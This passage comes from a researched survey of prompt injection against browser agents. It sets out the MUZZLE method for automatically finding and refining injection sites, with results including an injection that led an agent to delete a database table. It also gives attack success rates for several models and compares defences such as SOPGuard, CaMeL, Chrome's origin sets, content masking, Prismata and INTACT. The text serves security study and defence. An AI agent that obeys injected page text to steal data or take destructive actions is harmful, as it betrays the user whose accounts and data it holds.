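1. It runs the agent on the harmless task and records everything the agent's model reads and writes. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to learn which steps are needed.
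2. It looks for places on the visited pages where an outsider could write, such as a comment. It ranks them by how likely the agent is to see them, what permissions the attacker needs and how much text fits.
3. It puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again, to see what surrounds the placeholder in the model's input. It then replaces the placeholder with different injections and asks the model for its next step each time.
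4. When an injection changes the next step, the program puts it on the page and runs the whole task. If the attack fails because the agent ignored the text, the program rewords it. If the agent never saw the text, the program tries another place.

Testing an injection on a single step is much faster than repeating the whole task. It also accounts for context, since the same words may work after one page and fail after another. The attacker needs only a copy of the agent and a way to watch the traffic between it and the model's provider, not access to the model's weights. This is less than WebMirage requires. The attacker can then post the finished injection from an ordinary user account on the target site.

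Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on isolated copies of four web applications and gave the agents the logins they needed. MUZZLE found 44 attacks that fully achieved their aim across three models and two harnesses, including three that crossed from one application to another. In one, the user asked the agent to browse classified ads, and an injection there sent the agent to a company database, where it deleted a table.

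### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

An agent may begin to follow an injection but fail to do what the attacker wanted, which *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) calls "security by incompetence". *WASP* was an early test of browser agents that counted attempts and successes separately. Researchers at Meta placed simple handwritten injections on copies of a discussion forum and a site for programmers. The agents began to follow the injection 16–86% of the time, depending on the model and the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal only 0–17% of the time.

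Syros and colleagues criticize WASP for relying on hand-chosen injection sites and texts, and they found a smaller gap. The table totals their results for GPT-4o in the Browser Use harness, with five runs per goal.

| Where the attack began | Runs | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Discussion forum | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Classified advertisements | 15 | 11 | 5 |
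| Attacks on a second application | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 43 (78%) | 18 (33%) |

MUZZLE could revise its attack during each run, so these percentages are not the chance that a single injection works. They also come from a model released in 2024.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the goals. Stealing login details on the forum succeeded in all four runs in which the agent adopted that goal. Making a code repository send notifications to an outsider never succeeded, because the agent had to complete a long form. GPT-4o also tended to stop pursuing the attacker's goal when the injection used words such as "delete", so part of its resistance was a reaction to alarming language.

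The number of completed attacks is the better measure of present harm, although it can miss damage along the way, such as when an agent opens a private document and then gets stuck. The number of times an agent adopts the attacker's goal is a better guide to future harm, because an agent that gets better at filling in long forms will also get better at filling them in for an attacker. Improvements in capability can therefore make a system less safe even if its resistance to injection stays the same.

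### The rates that developers report

Few developers publish comparable figures. In June 2026, the news site VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors, which link a chat assistant to services such as email. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a general test set of 97 agent tasks. Only Anthropic reported results for a browser agent.

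Anthropic's figures go back to August 2025, when it piloted its Chrome extension and reported that new safeguards had reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November, the company tested Opus 4.5 and three other models with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. It later replaced this test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers.

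| Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0% |

Anthropic ran all these tests itself. The rates are shares of the attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes never reaches the injection. So even in the test with 100 attempts, the 1.4% is the success rate of an average attempt, and an attacker who can keep trying would have a higher chance of success. The figures without safeguards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the July system card for Opus 5, which also lists 3.70% for Opus 5 in what seems to be the same test.

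In the two rows for Opus 4.5, the safeguards of November 2025 stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the old test, but hardly any in the new one. The 1.4% success rate in the old test therefore greatly understated what a better attacker could do. The old test also became too easy for the models. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all had a 0% attack success rate on it without any filters, although Anthropic had changed its grading method in the meantime.

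For the newer models, the safeguards include improved filters and the classifier that checks actions. They reduce Mythos 5's failure rate from 29.7% to zero. If an attacker gets past them, Mythos 5 itself will offer little protection, while Sonnet 5 would be much safer. Fable 5 was the only newer model to fail with safeguards on, in 0.3% of cases, and Anthropic considers all of these low in severity.

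Newer models are not always more robust. Opus 4.8 came out about six months after Opus 4.5, but without safeguards it followed 31.5% of the injections in the harder test. That rate fell to 17.8% when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Opus 5 did slightly worse without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the attacks a user might face, the result couldn't rule out a failure rate of around 2%, because a system that fails in 2.3% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. The scenarios weren't a random sample, and they couldn't include attacks that don't exist yet.

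#### Results in other settings

The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing and on how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

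The comparison shows that a single "injection rate" for a model would mean very little, because a rate of zero in coding is almost no help in predicting the same model's rate in a browser. It doesn't prove that graphical interfaces cause the weakness, since the two settings differ in many other ways.

The security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Some competing models had rates of up to 92%. In a later Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Outside testing deserves more trust than a developer's own, though this test was not specific to browsers.

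### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent visits *n* hostile pages, and each has a probability *p* of a successful injection. The agent resists a given page with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, it resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one successful attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each hostile page independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one of 100 pages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives a few other cases.

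| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, as for Fable 5 with safeguards | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.8%, as for Opus 5 alone | 32% | 98% |

The 63% figure assumes independence, meaning that whether the agent resists one page is no guide to whether it will resist the next. This is often false. If the same attacker puts the same text on 100 pages, an agent that ignores it once will probably ignore it every time. With a 1% risk per page, the total risk can range from 1%, if all 100 pages succeed or fail together, to 100%, if exactly one page succeeds each time but nobody knows which.

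Gray Swan's results show a 4.7% attack success rate with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, probably because the attempts had the same targets and the model was robust in some situations whatever the attacker tried. Attacks by unrelated people on different sites should be closer to independent.

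*n* counts only hostile pages. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would meet an injection about once every three and a half years, and most of those injections would not be designed to get anything from the user. Someone browsing at random would be very unlikely to meet 100 hostile pages. But attackers can send emails and calendar invitations or post comments on popular pages instead of waiting for random visits.

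From the attacker's side, independence hardly matters. Someone who sends an injection to 10,000 people whose agents read it can expect

10,000 × 1% = 100

successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are related. Even at 0.3%, the attacker can expect 30. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so a rate that looks reassuring to one user may still be profitable for a criminal.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can access. The expected loss is the number of attempted attacks, times the success rate, times the average loss per successful attack. Logging an agent in to a user's accounts doesn't necessarily change the success rate, but it can raise the loss from a bad summary to a stolen mailbox. A browser agent also tends to face more attempts than a chatbot. A 1% success rate might be tolerable in a chatbot that can only mislead its user, but far too high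 in an agent that can reset the user's passwords.

### Reducing the risk or removing it

OpenAI wrote in its account of the Atlas attacker that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely to be fully "solved". Because the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, the company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, named automated attackers, reinforcement learning and fast responses as the way "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Fortune, 2025).

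The results for Opus 5 are the best argument for continuing to train models. In about eight months, the success rate of strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus models fell from 17.6% to 3.8% without any filters, and the rate for Sonnet 5 was lower still. This reduces the number of victims, even if a few attacks always get through. Training can also help with injections that no filter recognizes, since the agent's model has the user's request and can detect when a page is steering it away from that request.

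There are reasons to be cautious about this progress. Anthropic trains new models on attacks that worked against older ones, so Opus 5 may have seen attacks similar to those in the test, while Opus 4.5 could not have. The poor results of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also show that a robust model's successor may not be robust. And a developer's own attacker can use more computing power than most criminals and read the agent's private reasoning, but it may miss ideas that outsiders try, such as Zenity's instructions in Hebrew.

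The main disagreement is about how well resistance to current attacks predicts resistance to future ones. Safeguards that worked in Anthropic's old test failed in its new one, which suggests that it predicts poorly, at least when attackers improve. A headline claim that the problem may be solved therefore goes too far, and Anthropic doesn't make that claim itself. In November 2025, it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. On its help page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic still calls prompt injection the biggest risk of such tools and tells users that the extension "still carries inherent risks" despite its classifiers.

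The two companies and the NCSC largely agree that there is no guarantee against injection. Continued training is worthwhile because it lowers *p*, but no published result justifies treating *p* as zero. OpenAI therefore advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out whenever a task didn't require an account, and otherwise to limit which sites it could use while signed in.

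## Restrictions enforced outside the model

Suppose an injection has worked, and the model tries to open the user's inbox. The harness still has to perform the click, the browser has to send the request, and the mail provider has to accept it. Software at any of these points can stop the attack without recognizing the injected text, so this defense can also work against new attacks.

Software that enforces restrictions outside the model can't easily distinguish an attack from a legitimate task, because some users do want the agent to open their inbox. Each restriction therefore blocks some legitimate tasks, makes users wait, or requires them to make more decisions.

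### Giving the agent less access

Atlas's logged-out mode kept the agent away from the user's accounts, and a separate browser profile does much the same. Each profile stores its own cookies, so an agent in a new profile can't read mail or place orders in the user's name, whatever an injection tells it to do. The agent can still leak what the user put in the request or give a false summary. This separation rules out many tasks people want a browser agent for, such as answering mail.

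A user can also keep the agent's browser profile logged in to only a few accounts. Someone who wants help with shopping could sign in to the grocer's site and nothing else, so an injection might change the order but couldn't reach the mailbox. Each extra login weakens this protection until the user signs out.

Another option is to block certain sites, such as a password manager's. A list of permitted sites is stricter than a list of blocked ones, because it also excludes any new address an attacker registers. Either list depends on code that correctly identifies which site an address leads to, and *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) reports a way around this check in Browser Use. Even a working list can't distinguish between actions on a permitted site, so an agent allowed to use a forum could also post private data there. Even though he founded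 a company that runs a browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) goes further in *Building Browser Agents* and argues for replacing general-purpose agents with specialized tools whose limits are written in code.

In October 2025, Meta published a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers changes that send no data to anyone, such as deleting a file.

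An agent that reads the open web, is logged in and can click has all three properties. A page summariser can't click, and a logged-out agent has no access to private data. An agent confined to a company's internal site avoids untrustworthy input, but only if no outsider can post or send anything there. Limiting an agent to two properties, as the rule requires, doesn't make it safe. An injection can still make a logged-out agent post spam, or make a summariser recommend a fraudulent shop.

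### Asking the user

When an agent needs all three properties, the usual safeguard is to ask the user before a risky step. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which compares each address with a fixed list of sensitive sites and asks the user before the agent opens a bank or medical site. Chrome also asks before it signs in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or hand the step to the user.

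An injection can't change the fixed list, but the check on consequential steps is less certain because it depends on recognizing which steps are consequential. This failed in Atlas, whose safeguards stopped it from completing a purchase on Amazon but let it ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

Confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. People ignored between a tenth and a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. They seem to ignore warnings partly out of habit. In a brain-imaging study from 2015, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same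 warning.

These studies predate browser agents, but they suggest that confirmations are much less effective when they appear often and are usually unnecessary. If users approve a malicious request with probability *a*, confirmation multiplies the attack's success rate by *a*. For example, if users approve 90% of malicious requests, confirmation stops only one in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed.

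The wording of the approval question matters too. In one of Hossen's tests, GPT-5.5 described a new access grant as clearing an obstacle to the user's task. A user asked to approve the step based on that description would probably have agreed. The browser can instead write the question itself and name the sites and data involved, which makes such a mistake less likely.

### Tracking where data came from

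Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to ask only when the agent is about to write one site's data into another site. They built it into BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers from their tests. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Sam's email address in a message at mail.example, and later to fill in a form on forum.example. An injection on the forum asks for the address. SOPGuard then works as follows:

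1. When the agent reads the message, SOPGuard saves the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin, (https, mail.example, 443).
2. When the agent replies to the user with Sam's address, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which new pieces of data the reply contains and which saved items they come from. The address gets its own entry in the database and inherits the mail site's label. Data drawn from several sites inherits all their labels.
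3. When the agent tries to type the address into the form, SOPGuard looks up the text and compares its labels with the forum's origin. The two differ, because (https, mail.example, 443) ≠ (https, forum.example, 443).
4. SOPGuard holds the text back and opens a pop-up that names both origins. It lets the agent type the address only if the user clicks "Approve".

More formally, let *O*ₓ be the set of labels on a text *x*, and let *o*(*w*) be the origin of the page *w* where the agent wants to write it. SOPGuard asks the user if

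there is a label *o* in *O*ₓ with *o* ≠ *o*(*w*).

The second step is the hardest. If a cautious system labeled everything the agent writes with every site it has visited, then after one look at the mailbox, even a reply about the forum's own posts would trigger a warning. Asking the model which sites' data it used avoids most of these false alarms. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with the correct ones by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. With data from two to ten sites, GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

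On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00, both with injections and in the frame tests without an attacker. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on four test sets, but its running time rose by 2.07–5.79% and the extra model calls cost money. A filter for injections would be a poor substitute, since none of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tried on similar pages had both few misses and few false alarms. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41–64% of the pages with an injection, depending on the destination.

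The 0.00 result depends on the user refusing every malicious request. The tests did not measure what people would click or show how often ordinary users would see the pop-up. When an agent copies ingredients from the soup site to the grocer, each ingredient is labeled with the soup site's origin, which differs from the grocer's. Taken literally, the rule could trigger a separate pop-up for each one, and the user would soon learn to approve them without reading.

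An attacker can also target the labels. The injection on the forum might try to get the model to label Sam's address as coming from the forum, so that the origins match and no question appears. Wang and colleagues tried this in 100 cases. Handwritten attacks made almost no difference, and optimized ones raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more attempts. The attack is difficult because the injection has to make the model both mislabel the address and type it. It also fails if the database already holds the exact text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible and that SOPGuard may work less well with weaker models.

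SOPGuard cannot detect harm within one site, because the origins match. An agent could forward an email from within the mailbox without triggering a question. The check applies to text that the agent types into pages, so it does not cover a click that approves another company's access. The tools that Wang and colleagues describe as triggering the check fill in or type text, so it may also miss an agent that opens a web address containing a stolen password, as Comet did.

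### Planning before reading

SOPGuard uses a model to identify where data came from because an agent's ordinary reasoning doesn't reliably record it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restructures the agent so that ordinary software can do so. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with all the steps. A second model reads untrusted content but has no tools and can only supply values for the program. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources of each value and checks them against security rules before each tool call. Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control.

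Suppose the user wants the date of Anna's dinner in the calendar. The program finds Anna's email, extracts the date and creates an event. If the email also contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox, it has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that reads the email can't add one.

CaMeL protects the control flow (which steps happen) better than the data flow (which values the steps use). An email can still supply the wrong date, for example. Rules about where values come from can limit the damage, for instance by stopping the program from sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted email. On AgentDojo, a test set in which agents use tools for tasks such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

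Restrictions are harder to enforce on a website than on a set of tools. A tool for sending email always sends email, but on a shop's page the same click command can buy a product, reply to an attacker's review or open an advertisement. Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prismata* that software has to read the page to know what a click will do, and the page also contains the attacker's text. The agent's next step often depends on the page as well. If the grocer has no leeks, the agent has to see this before choosing a replacement. Villa and colleagues say CaMeL struggles with such tasks because it has to plan every action in advance.

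*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) discusses two attempts to keep the plan separate anyway. Foerster and colleagues have a model write the whole plan before it sees any page, which protects the plan but makes it inflexible. Piet and colleagues replace clicks with trusted programming interfaces so that steps have fixed meanings again, but someone has to build and maintain an interface for every site the agent uses.

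### Chrome's origin sets and action checker

Google's design for Chrome, published in December 2025, lets the planning model read pages but limits which sites it can visit and what it can do on them. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant. In the full design, the agent can read some of these origins without acting on them, and can read, click and type on others. Google calls this division Agent Origin Sets. In the soup example, the recipe site might be read-only and the grocer writable, while the mail provider would be in neither set. If a comment makes the planning model try to open the inbox, the gating function has to approve the new origin first. The gating function receives no untrusted page content, so the comment can't influence it directly.

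The full design also hides frames from unrelated origins and allows data to move only to writable sites. A fixed check blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because the model could otherwise put stolen data in the address.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page content. If it vetoes the action, the planning model has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures the planning model can return control to the user. The design follows CaMeL in keeping one model away from untrusted text, but the planning model still reads the page.

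These measures would make it much harder for an injection in a recipe comment to make the agent access an unrelated mailbox. They help less when the task involves the mailbox, since both sites are then relevant. The critic may also lack the information to spot a bad choice. For example, if an injection makes the agent pick an overpriced brand of leeks, adding them to the basket still looks like part of the task.

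Google's first version tracked only the writable origins. This may explain why Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few weeks later. Parker doesn't report an attack success rate or how many legitimate tasks the checks interrupt, so outsiders can't tell how well the checks balance security and usability. He says Google tests the defences with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the security boundaries.

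Origins can also be misleading within a page. Outside companies' scripts, such as those for advertising, often write text and buttons into a site's page, and the browser then treats these as the site's own. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) examined the landing pages of 1,270 websites and found that the standard method of going by origin missed 58.7% of the page elements that Iqbal traced to a third party. Chrome can hide an advertisement that sits in a frame, but the same advertisement would pass an origin check if a script had written it into the page.

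### Rules and labels for each website

ceLLMate, a research design by Meng, Feng and colleagues from December 2025, puts the restriction between the browser and the website. Nikolić and colleagues describe it as a sandbox that applies detailed rules to each HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a site. A rule might allow the request that puts leeks in a basket but block the one that changes the delivery address. Such a rule could prevent harm within one site, and it would apply whatever sentence had persuaded the agent.

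The software first needs a description of what each request does. According to Iqbal, ceLLMate assumes that each website publishes these descriptions for its own requests. This moves much of the work from the user to website owners, who would have to write the descriptions and update them whenever the site changed. Iqbal doubts that owners would do this, because they have been slow to adopt even established security mechanisms.

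Untrusted content masking, Nikolić and colleagues' own proposal, also requires help from website owners, but less of it. The owner marks the parts of a page that may contain other people's text, such as reviews and comments. Software then replaces each marked part with a labelled placeholder before the agent receives the page. On the soup page, the agent would see the recipe and a placeholder labelled "user comment" in place of the stranger's words.

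When a task needs information from the hidden text, the agent can send a question to a second, isolated model that reads the text but may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. If the question is whether a comment mentions a nut allergy, an injection in the comment can change the answer from "yes" to "no", but it can't replace the answer with an instruction to open another site, because an instruction isn't a permitted form of answer.

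Nikolić and colleagues tested the method with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites of their own. The agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, but the typical cost per task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to read. In a separate test, none of the strengthened attacks from WASP succeeded.

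They also tested the agent on 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site for programmers. It could still do most of them, but it couldn't, for example, say which new feature someone had requested, because the answer had to be free text. Allowing free-text answers once the user approved them restored the lost tasks, but it also made the guarantee depend on the user's attention again.

Even without free text, the guarantee holds only if the website's owner is honest and every untrusted part of the page is labelled correctly. The researchers needed only 15–30 rules to label each of the three real sites they marked by hand. If an owner provides no labels, a language model can suggest them from the page's structure, with all text removed so that an injection can't influence the model. This approach found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on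 GitLab. These gaps are serious because a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, as Iqbal notes.

The other weakness is that the isolated model can return wrong values. If the agent looks for the most urgent of several bug reports, an attacker can make the isolated model describe the wrong report as urgent, so the agent works on that one. Nikolić and colleagues found such attacks on GitLab when they assumed full control over the isolated model's answers. The risk is smaller for ratings and reviews, because the isolated model reads each review separately and one malicious review can't change its output for the others.

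### Working out the limits from the page

Prismata, a prototype from the University of California, Berkeley, needs no labels or maps from website owners. It tries to determine from the page and the user's task which text the agent needs and which buttons it may use. But a model makes these decisions, and the same injection that manipulates the agent could also manipulate that model.

In Prismata, Villa and colleagues avoid most of this risk by limiting what the deciding model receives. A browser stores a page as a tree, in which a button sits inside a section, that section inside a larger one, and so on up to the root. For each button, link or form field, the model receives only the user's task and the chain of elements from the root down to that item. A comment elsewhere on the page isn't part of the chain, so it can't affect the decision. If the task is to order ingredients, Prismata disables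 a button for changing the password because it falls outside the task.

Sometimes the chain passes through a stranger's text. Prismata therefore also works down the tree from the root, labeling each element before reading its contents. When it reaches a section called "Reviews", for example, it marks everything in it as user content, and no text inside can raise its own trust level. Depending on the task, Prismata then removes the section or makes it read-only. Ordinary code enforces these decisions each time the agent acts.

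Villa and colleagues examined more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular websites. Of these pieces, 1.2% lay on the chain to an item the agent could use. They estimate that the two checks together leave about 0.1% of the chains exposed.

In the main tests, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the completion rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks that the unprotected agent could do. This share might be different for a more capable agent.

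Prismata limits actions to the task but can't check whether the agent performs the task well. If the user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read reviews, and a fake review can influence its choice. The prototype also works only with text, so it doesn't yet protect agents that use screenshots. Like content masking, Prismata assumes the website itself isn't malicious.

### Deciding on one element at a time

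Content masking and Prismata both let one model plan using whatever remains of the page, so an injection they fail to remove can still affect every later decision. In October 2026, Iqbal proposed INTACT, a design in which the planning model decides on each element separately. For each decision, the model receives the user's request, the element's own markup and text, and a list of the operations chosen so far, but not the text of any other element.

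The paper is named after its main principle, that an element's powers should depend on what it is and where it came from, not on its wording. Browsers already work this way. A link can open a page and a form can send data, while a paragraph can do neither. INTACT records what each element can do and which company's script created or changed it. The harness rejects any click the model proposes on a paragraph, and it asks the user before allowing any action on a third party's element.

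Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, each with one inserted attack. To simulate the worst case, he told the model to obey any injected instruction. A conventional planner that received the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and each of these would at most have produced a request for the user's consent.

Most of those attacks used the attacker's own elements, typically a "Continue" button that looked like the next step in a form. INTACT was much better at containing text meant to make the agent click something else on the page. The planner never copied the private data that an attack targeted, because it didn't have the data when it decided on the attacker's field, although in one case it guessed the first word.

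The remaining attacks could still do harm, because a user might well approve a click on "Continue". But INTACT would ask fairly rarely. In 979 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack, it would not have asked the user anything. In over half of the other 112, the question was about a consent dialog, such as a cookie pop-up. This is some of the best evidence so far that a browser can ask about risky steps without asking all the time, although it comes from plans for single pages that no agent carried out.

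The design makes the agent lose some ability to do tasks. A model acting as judge found that in 3.7% of the tasks, only the conventional planner chose suitable elements. The true loss may be larger, because the judge couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of the plans, and it called 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Tasks such as finding the cheapest product are especially difficult because the planner can't compare the text of different elements.

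INTACT is also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. The extra model calls cost about a quarter of a cent per task. Iqbal estimates that making many of these calls in parallel would reduce the median to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built this version.

INTACT is also limited by how it defines a third party, because it trusts whatever a website's own server and scripts deliver. A reader's comment stored on the soup site would normally count as the site's own content, so INTACT wouldn't ask before clicking a link in it. The comment still couldn't influence decisions about other elements. Content masking and Prismata are better suited to such comments, while INTACT is better at finding advertisements and other material that outside scripts have added.

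### Which defence addresses which harm

Of these browser designs, only Chrome's architecture has reached a widely used product. SOPGuard, ceLLMate, content masking, Prismata and INTACT are research prototypes, and so is CaMeL, which targets agents that use tools. The prototypes can't be ranked by their results, because each team used its own attacks and tasks. INTACT's 12.8% comes from a test in which the model was told to obey every injection, and it counts requests that a user could still refuse, so it doesn't mean that INTACT is weaker than Prismata, whose figure is 0.7%.

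None of the designs directly controls what an agent saves to its memory. The false telephone number from a fake bank site, for example, contains no command, and saving it writes nothing to another website. Origin labels like SOPGuard's could help if the agent stored one with each memory, since the label would show that the number didn't come from the bank. SOPGuard labels data in the current session, and its tests don't cover long-term memory.

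The table assumes that the model follows any injection it can read. A forged action is one that an attacker on one site makes the agent perform on another.

| Defence | Status | Theft across sites | Forged actions | Harm within one site | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out agent or separate profile | In use | Protects accounts the agent isn't logged in to | Protects the same accounts | Leaves only public actions | No |
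| Blocked sites | In use | Protects blocked sites | Protects blocked sites | Only by blocking the whole site | No |
| User confirmation | In use | If the user notices | If the user notices | If the step triggers a question | Only if the agent asks before saving |
| Chrome's origin sets and critic | In use, first version simplified | Limits it to sites relevant to the task | Limits them to sites relevant to the task | The critic may veto the step | No |
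| SOPGuard | Prototype | Asks before the agent types the data | Only if the agent types another site's data | No | No |
| CaMeL | Prototype for tools | Prevents added steps and checks data sources | Prevents added steps | Prevents added steps, but not all wrong values | No |
| ceLLMate | Prototype | If a rule forbids the request | If a rule forbids the request | If a rule forbids the request | No |
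| Content masking | Prototype | Stops commands in masked text | Stops commands in masked text | Stops commands, but not wrong values | Only for masked text |
| Prismata | Prototype | Disables actions outside the task | Disables actions outside the task | Disables actions outside the task | Only for removed text |
| INTACT | Prototype | Only between parties on the same page | Only between parties on the same page | Limits each text to its own element | No |
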